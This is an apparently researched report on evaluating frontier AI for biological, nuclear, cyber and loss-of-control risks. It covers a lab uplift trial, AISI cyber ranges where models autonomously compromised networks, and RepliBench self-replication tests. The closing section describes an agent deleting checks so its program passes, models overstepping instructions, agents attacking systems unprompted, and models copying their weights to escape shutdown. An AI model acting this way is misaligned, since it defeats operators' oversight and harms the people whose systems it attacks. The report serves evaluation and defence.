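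Each volunteer could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the equipment and materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

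To prevent bias, the organisers registered the trial's main measure of success in advance. Two coordinators who played no part in the assessment collected and shuffled the samples from both groups, so the assessors did not know whose work they were judging. The researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the study had ended, but before they knew which volunteers belonged to which group.

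The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

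The interval is wide because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group also completed the cell-growing task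 about six days sooner on average.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial, so this analysis is exploratory. The model estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. It gave a 95% probability that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% probability that AI helped at all. For completing all three central tasks, the same model estimated a ratio of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, well below the near tripling that multiplying 1.42 across three tasks would suggest.

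The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, even when they ran out of time or failed near the end.

The trial also suggests why models that beat virologists on written tests helped beginners so little. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but when volunteers had to choose pieces of DNA, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that an expert might have spotted. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the other group, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

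Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. Over the weeks, volunteers with AI grew less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. How people used the models may explain some of the difficulty, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. But neither heavier use nor more photographs predicted success at growing cells, which differs from what AISI found in its internal studies.

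### Why sceptics and worried readers both cite the trial

Sceptics cite the trial because it tested the claim directly and found no significant effect on the main measure. It also showed that forecasters had expected too much. The volunteers worked in generous conditions, with a fully equipped laboratory, all the materials they needed, simplified DNA work and models without filters. Someone planning an attack would have to arrange the laboratory and materials, avoid attention and join the separate tasks into one project. If novices rarely finished under the trial's conditions, they would probably do worse in a makeshift laboratory.

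Worried readers note that success rates were too low for the trial to detect even a fairly large effect, and that the AI group led at nearly every step. They add that a real attacker could learn to use the models better or start with more experience. Hong and colleagues themselves say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, takes the trial both as evidence of a gap between knowledge and laboratory ability and as a sign that AI could give some uplift.

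The sceptics have the better case on how much mid-2025 models helped novices. The combined estimate makes it unlikely that the models multiplied a novice's success at a typical task by more than about 2.6, and the most likely effect was modest. The trial is much weaker as evidence against danger from AI in general, because the volunteers were beginners and the models are now more than a year old.

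Other trials show a similar difference between work on paper or screen and work in a laboratory. The table draws mainly on a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Year | Participants | Setting | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 red teams | Planning exercise | No significant uplift |
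| 2024 | 30 experts, tested by Anthropic | Planning exercise, mixed CBRN subjects | No significant uplift |
| 2025 | Volunteers, tested by Anthropic | Planning exercise | Scores 2.53 times higher with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 2025 | 8 people, tested by Anthropic | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory | Trend in favour of AI, but too few people to judge |
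| 2026 | 57 novices | Biology tasks on a computer | Answers 4.16 times as accurate |
| 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant uplift on the main measure |

In the ten-person trial, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), people who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common but complex procedure using either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1. The 57-person study used models of the same generation as the large laboratory trial, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the difference between their results is probably not due to better models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater in digital analysis than in physical work. However, the ratios in the table measure different things, and a fourfold gain in correct answers does not measure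 how many more people could finish an experiment.

No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's contributor thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money, since LAB-Bench, a leading set of biology questions, cost even more, at $2.9 million. The post proposes a large trial of several models about every six months, with cheaper tests of each new model in between. Developers would prepare safeguards before a trial showed they were needed. This schedule makes sense when a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it would not work for a model with published weights.

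### What developers have concluded

Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached this conclusion for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and for Mythos 5.1 in September. It also treats the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, according to its *Transparency Hub*.

The CB-1 finding is partly a precaution. The summary of the Mythos 5.1 card says that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed section says that it is hard to be fully confident, and that the company has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them. Anthropic took a similar approach in 2025. Its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 said it could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4, so the company released that model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's tests no longer provide good evidence that a novice could not make a weapon with its model,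 but the company has not shown that a novice could. The finding is therefore compatible with the weak results of the laboratory trial.

The tests behind the finding include the VCT and two long virology tasks that SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop. In these tasks, an AI agent has to plan the whole process of obtaining a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards for that threshold are in place. Outsiders would then learn less about how far past the threshold a model has gone.

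CB-2 is harder to judge. The threshold used to refer to expert-backed teams with moderate resources, but Anthropic has reworded it. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. A model now crosses CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and deploy a new weapon. The new wording gives testers a clearer comparison, but it may set a higher bar, since a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing those specialists.

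To judge Mythos 5.1 against CB-2, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 3 meant the model was as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered insights that few experts in the world could provide. No one gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, while two chemists gave it a 3 and a third gave it a 0.

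The reviewers found the model strong at summarising research and at planning, but it rarely had original ideas. It was overconfident, made errors of scale and sometimes presented guesses as figures. It readily corrected its plans when challenged, so people who knew enough to notice its mistakes were best placed to benefit. This fits the laboratory trial, in which novices could not tell good advice from bad.

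Another exercise suggests a higher risk. The Frontier Design Group, an outside partner, paired each of five biologists with someone skilled at using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and planning a defence differs from building a weapon. Even so, the exercise suggests that a model can make up for some missing specialist knowledge, which is close to what CB-2 describes.

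Anthropic says it holds its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty", and has given Mythos 5.1 the same extra restrictions on advanced biology that its predecessor had. This caution seems right, because the judgement depends heavily on the opinions of a small panel whose three chemists disagreed sharply.

Outside organisations built several of the tests, ran the crop-disease exercise and supplied experts. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself and made the final decision. The card also reports that METR separately tested whether the model could automate AI research, and that its findings agreed with Anthropic's. The card's section on chemical and biological weapons includes no comparable conclusion from an outside body, though a government institute could provide one.

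### Biological design tools

Besides language models, biological design tools could also matter for weapons. These AI systems learn from the sequences and structures of DNA, RNA and proteins, and can propose new ones. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete virus genomes. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses that infect and kill bacteria but do not infect people.

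These tools matter mainly to the skilled group, because someone has to know what to ask for, make the design and test it. A general-purpose agent could reduce the skill required by operating the tools for a less experienced user. AISI's plasmid test examines part of this ability by checking whether the model can use biology software.

Anthropic tests a related skill with the company Dyno Therapeutics. In one exercise, a model predicts how RNA sequences will behave and designs better ones, and Anthropic compares its results with those of 57 leading American specialists in applying machine learning to biology. In another, the model predicts which changes to a virus's outer shell will still let the virus assemble. Both tasks have measurable answers, and neither requires designing a weapon.

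Published government testing has paid less attention to the design tools themselves. AISI says it primarily evaluates general-purpose language models. Testers who choose models by the amount of computation used in training could also miss design tools. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a genomics model with 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that outperformed one with 40 billion. A small laboratory could build a tool of that size without attracting the attention a new frontier model receives.

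Some people in and around government have relevant expertise. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, a biologist who built up NIST's capacity to test models for national security risks, discusses chatbots, agents and design tools as parts of one problem. In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the lab is meant to use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats. This work is mainly defensive, and it leaves open which public body, if any, will routinely test new design tools.

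### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Outsiders have more difficulty testing AI models for nuclear weapons risks than for biological ones. Much of the physics is public, but the details needed to build a working weapon are secret, and a well-chosen test question might itself reveal classified information. Therefore, only agencies with staff who hold security clearances can write and grade realistic tests.

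In the United States that agency is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. It has worked with Anthropic on tests of the company's models and on a classifier meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones about topics like power stations and medicine. This arrangement lets the government contribute its knowledge without revealing secrets to the developer.

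Materials are an even greater obstacle for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. A model cannot supply enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either normally takes the resources of a state. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, takes much less scientific knowledge to build, so a test of a model's knowledge is weak evidence of whether an attacker could build one.

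The public can check very little of this work. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives scores and expert ratings for chemical and biological risks but has no section on nuclear weapons. Readers have to rely on the agency and the company to act on the classified test results.

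## Cyberattacks

Tests for cyberattacks can be more realistic than tests for weapons, because a model can attack a private computer network by itself. Britain has published the most detailed results. The American government has its own cyber benchmark, but it is classified.

### Who might attack, and what they might attack

People with little skill might use a model to carry out attacks that only experts can manage today. Skilled criminals and state hackers might use one to work faster and attack many more targets. Some organisations now escape serious attacks because amateurs cannot get in and experts spend their time on more valuable targets, and AI could weaken both protections.

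Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals. This is mildly reassuring about catastrophes, since most criminals want money and gain nothing from leaving a city without water. But the few people who do want mass harm could also get better tools, and a criminal might do more damage than they intended.

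The catastrophic case is an attack on critical national infrastructure. Britain counts 13 sectors as critical, including transport, water, energy and defence, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. In an assessment of the threat up to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) singled out poorly secured operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and switches. It said attackers already exploit newly published flaws within days, and AI would almost certainly shorten this time. Operators of industrial equipment often cannot install a fix that fast, because they may have to stop the machinery to do it.

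In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* quotes a narrower NCSC forecast from the same month, that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on such infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so this forecast could come true without anyone getting hurt. Serious attacks are already common. In its 2025 review, the NCSC classed 204 of 429 incidents as "nationally significant", a label that covers events far smaller than a catastrophe.

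### From a break-in to mass harm

Taking over a network does not by itself injure anyone. To cause mass harm through a power station, for example, an attacker would also have to reach the equipment, make it do something dangerous, and keep the operators from recovering quickly.

AISI has tested parts of this chain on three cyber ranges. The Last Ones is a weakly defended office network, Cooling Tower includes simulated industrial controls, and Zero Energy is a better-protected company network.

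| Link in the chain | What public tests cover |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | Partly tested: models look for software flaws, but the ranges have given them a starting position inside |
| Taking control of the network | Tested on The Last Ones and Zero Energy |
| Avoiding or outrunning defenders | Tested in separate exercises, but not in a full attack against people who respond |
| Reaching industrial controls | Tested on one small simulation, Cooling Tower |
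| Causing dangerous physical effects | Assumed |
| Preventing a quick recovery | Assumed |

Whether a takeover of a plant's controls turns into a disaster depends on safety devices, spare parts and staff who can run the equipment by hand. Plant engineers know more about these than AI testers do, so a government needs both to estimate the danger. It also has to consider many smaller attacks happening at once, because repair crews who could restore one water company in a day might need weeks to restore twenty.

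Attackers could also cause a catastrophe if a model found a weakness in a widely used form of encryption, because they could exploit it in banks and government offices at the same time. A test on one simulated network would not measure that danger. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency called discoveries by frontier AI companies, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

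### Short puzzles and software flaws

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels, for technical non-experts, apprentices, practitioners and experts. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

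Puzzles test one skill at a time, while a real attack requires dozens of linked steps across several machines. Ghanem (2025) adds in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that puzzles are less realistic and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders use. A high score on puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a model could finish an attack before somebody noticed.

Testers get closer to real hacking when they ask a model to find and exploit flaws in real software. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself.

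Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark for exploiting software flaws. It scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and 42.4% on a harder benchmark called ExploitGym. The model may have learnt about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit. In either case, 39% is the better guide to how the model would do with unfamiliar software. That score is still worrying, because an attacker needs only one working flaw in a popular program to threaten many machines.

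Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on individual tasks. Average success rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks. Average success in avoiding detection, the skill that matters most against a watchful defender, rose only from 51% to 52%.

### How long a task models can finish

For models that solve nearly every puzzle, AISI tracks the 80% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how it estimates this from a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon was 16 minutes, with a limit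 of 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows over a year by a factor of:

2^(12/*d*)

Revising the estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months raises the yearly growth in task length from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9. In a year, a task length of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

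Other estimates are similar. A study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which involved ten professional security experts, found that AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
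| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AISI, from METR's results | Software engineering | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends. Six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Because the longest task takes an expert only 12 hours, AISI can't use the suite to find where these models would start to fail. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

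Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The figure is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. There were only six long tasks, and AISI timed only a few people on them. A different six might have given a noticeably shorter or longer estimate.

An 80% success rate on single tasks is also weak evidence of how a model would do in an attack where many steps must succeed in a row. Testers need a cyber range to see whether models can keep going through a whole attack.

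### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network, and the attack ends with control of all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later also finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10.

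In a long attack, a small improvement at each step can take a model from almost never finishing to finishing often. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and the model had one try at each, it would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to have a 30% chance of finishing, and about 98.4% to have a 60% chance. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can try again, so these figures are not estimates of either checkpoint's skill.

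Ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer checkpoint was better at The Last Ones. Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, provides stronger evidence of improvement, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The earlier checkpoint never completed it, but the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

Of these public tests, Cooling Tower most closely resembles an attack on a power station or water plant. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint's success shows that a model can sometimes complete one small simulation. But real plants use varied and often very old equipment, so success on a single design does not show how well the skill would carry over to them.

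AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The test network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, and began building harder test networks.

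A model can improve at these tests without being trained to hack. AISI sees cyber skill emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, developers would find it hard to make a model much better at programming without also making it better at cyberattacks.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps. The designers of AISI's earlier ranges had planted a route for the attacker to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had none. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete path to the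 goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

The network had separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections included a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on individual machines. To succeed, a model had to obtain a credential for the research section's main administrator account. AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints. It also cut off internet access and separately monitored what they did.

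| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

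The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learnt from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The behaviour matters because a model that can only follow a familiar pattern will probably fail on a network whose designers have removed the familiar weaknesses.

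The result surprised the testers, who had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* adds that AISI had raised its forecasts of cyber progress throughout the year, but models still exceeded them. The institute built The Last Ones and Zero Energy to be long-lasting tests, but neither distinguished between the strongest models for more than a few months.

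These perfect records are good evidence that the models can defeat Zero Energy, but much weaker evidence about what share of other well-protected networks they could defeat, because every run attacked the same network.

At $168 each, attacks on 100 similar networks would cost $16,800 in tokens, which a small gang of skilled criminals could afford. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, cut the median cost by about 61%. An organisation that relies on being too expensive to attack may lose that protection within months.

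### How much the caveats take away

OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during AISI's tests, so the results show the danger if someone got past those safeguards or stole the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

A more serious problem is that a configuration mistake in the range's router let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer ones, although they still had no login credentials. AISI accepts that the models therefore began from "assumed compromise", a phrase Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Zero Energy was also supposed to test entry from outside, and it did not do so properly. The result still holds for the later stages of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol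 presumably had the same advantage on the same range and still failed.

AISI also switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well with the simulation. The goal was to obtain a credential, so this may have helped the models more than the other omissions did. The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later.

Other differences between the range and a real company could make a real attack harder or easier than the simulated one. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, ordinary users or old systems. A large modern network would take longer to explore, but its users and neglected machines would give an attacker more ways in. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

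The most important limit is that nobody watched the alarms or tried to remove the intruder, although the range had automated security software. A real security team might have shut the attack down in its first hour.

A faster model gives defenders less time to stop an attack. Suppose a security team has a 2% chance of noticing and stopping an attack in each hour it runs. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median run, would finish without being stopped about 42% of the time (0.98^42.6). At GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours, that rises to about 73%. The newer model would be harder to stop even if it were no better at hiding. This advantage would shrink or disappear if working faster also made the model easier to notice, and Zero Energy cannot show whether it does.

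Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks the models could do better with better software around them, a larger budget or a human guiding the attack. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a person, but a model that can complete an attack alone would greatly help an attacker with little skill, who would have to supply little more than the goal.

The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Haigh called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security the NCSC usually finds. He expected open-weight models to reach a comparable level during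 2027.

On this reading, which seems right, Zero Energy is strong evidence about organisations with ordinary security and no one monitoring for attacks, but weak evidence about the best-defended ones. Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours, and to disconnect old systems that they cannot update or monitor. By his own account, only the urgency of this advice is new, and the same measures would also help against human attackers.

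### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cyber capability. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

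In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI said the model's early test results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. In September it named Astra its first Critical model. The zero-days Astra found in browser and operating-system targets support this classification under the first definition. OpenAI released the model with safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card also places GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at the Critical level.

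Zero Energy later provided outside evidence for the second definition. The models received only a goal, faced a well-protected network, and devised attacks the designers had not planned for. According to CursDeGuvernare, AISI believes their behaviour supports OpenAI's rating. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for about three months when AISI published this result.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against "fully hardened" ones. AISI's network was also hardened, but it had the router mistake and lacked some protections, so the two organisations may have meant different things by the word. OpenAI's definition does not specify how strong a target's defences must be, or how many systems count as "many". The evidence therefore doesn't show whether Astra is just above or just below the line.

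The doubt matters little if the company applies its strictest safeguards either way, but it would matter a great deal if a rating just below Critical led to a release with weaker safeguards. It is therefore sensible for a developer to choose the higher level when the evidence conflicts. The rating does not mean that Astra could cause a catastrophe by itself, because both definitions concern the ability to break into systems and neither requires evidence about what would happen to a power grid or a hospital afterwards.

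### Do the tests predict real attacks?

Attackers have begun to use AI in ways that resemble the tests. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The attackers connect AI models to ordinary hacking tools, and the models plan steps, examine the results and adjust the next attempt. Some attacks have interrupted services or given intruders a foothold for further activity.

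These attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, but they exploited old weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools did not give the attackers abilities that ordinary attackers lack. This fits the expectation that AI would increase the number of attacks before it changed what attackers could do, as well as the results from The Last Ones, in which models succeeded against weak defences.

However, much of the reported activity involved searching internet-facing systems for a way in, a step that AISI's ranges mostly skip. The attacks are evidence that automated tools can sometimes get the initial access that models are given at the start of the tests. They can't be used to estimate how often this works, because organisations rarely notice or report failed attempts.

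At least one group has used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a previously unknown weakness. Google disrupted the campaign, which Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* calls the first of its kind. The campaign is direct evidence that the skill measured by vulnerability tests is useful to criminals or spies, though one case does not show that such attacks are common.

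In the most prominent British case, an attack in late November 2026 disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The government has not named the tools or explained what they did, and the investigation continues, so the attack is not yet evidence for or against any test result. Some services were still offline a week later, as CBS News reported, but regular payments continued. An attack on a major public service can fall well short of a catastrophe if the service's most important function keeps running.

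People who doubt that range results predict real harm can also point out that defenders use the same models. Speaking for the NCSC, Chichester told Expert Insights that the government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. If defenders fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, better models could make some systems safer. But the NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that become more vulnerable. Critical infrastructure with old equipment and slow repairs could easily be among the more vulnerable systems.

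Range results are therefore most useful for predicting attacks on networks that nobody monitors closely. They are a poor basis for estimating the chance of a disaster at a well-run power station, where staff would respond and safety equipment might limit the damage. They are also a poor guide to how many people will attempt such attacks, which depends on motives, access to the models and fear of getting caught. In separate incidents, AI agents have attacked real systems without being told to.

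AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of Zero Energy's network and to test models starting both outside and inside it. In April it also said it would build ranges with active monitoring and incident response, and track how AI-assisted searches for flaws perform on real systems. A range with defenders would show whether the strongest models can finish an attack before they are stopped. The government would need a water company's cooperation to test whether such an attack could then cut off a city's water.

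## Loss of control over AI systems

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people find it hard or impossible to regain control. It would start with an AI system doing something harmful that nobody had asked for, whereas in its cyber tests AISI gave each model a target and measured how far the model could get.

In 2023 the British government treated loss of control as a remote possibility. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given a few days before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023) placed it among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and noted that some experts thought it would never happen. By 30 November 2026 the tone had changed. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AISI believed AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could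 outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI added that this remained "highly uncertain".

### A threat model without an attacker

Testers who study weapons or hacking can start with a human attacker and work out what that person wants, can afford and finds difficult. In a loss of control, the AI system itself is the actor, and any goals it pursues come from a training process that its developer only partly understands. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so testers also have no records for estimating how often one might happen or how much damage it would do.

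Tests for loss of control have to measure a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Tests for biological risks can concentrate on ability because the threat model assumes a terrorist who wants to do harm. A model poses a loss-of-control risk only if it has both the skill to cause harm and a tendency to use that skill without instructions.

The tests are based on a scenario with three conditions: an AI system pursues something its operators did not want, it has the skills and access to act on it, and the operators cannot easily stop it. An agent told to make a program pass its checks might delete the checks, which would meet the first condition without malice or ambition. If the user notices and restores them, the operators are still in control, and the episode is an ordinary fault.

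Even a very rare tendency could matter because companies run their models so many times. In an invented example, a model harmfully oversteps its instructions on one task in 10,000, succeeds in one of every 100 such attempts, and goes uncorrected after one success in ten. The combined chance is one in 10 million per task. At five million tasks a day, an uncorrected success would happen about every two days. A test of 500 runs would have only about a 5% chance of catching even one overstep, and testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. The example assumes that the three probabilities are independent, although a model skilled enough to succeed is probably harder to stop as well.

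Testers put models in situations where they expect the behaviour to appear, because doing 30,000 long runs is impractical. This makes the behaviour easier to study, but the rates they measure are much higher than those in ordinary use, by an unknown amount.

### Whether a model could copy itself

Operators can normally stop a misbehaving model by switching it off. That would be much harder if the model had copied itself onto computers they did not know about, so UK AISI tests for self-replication. In spring 2025, it published RepliBench, its benchmark for emerging replication abilities. RepliBench divides the process into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on another computer, and keeping the copy running there.

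The *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute shows that models' success rate on simplified versions of such tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

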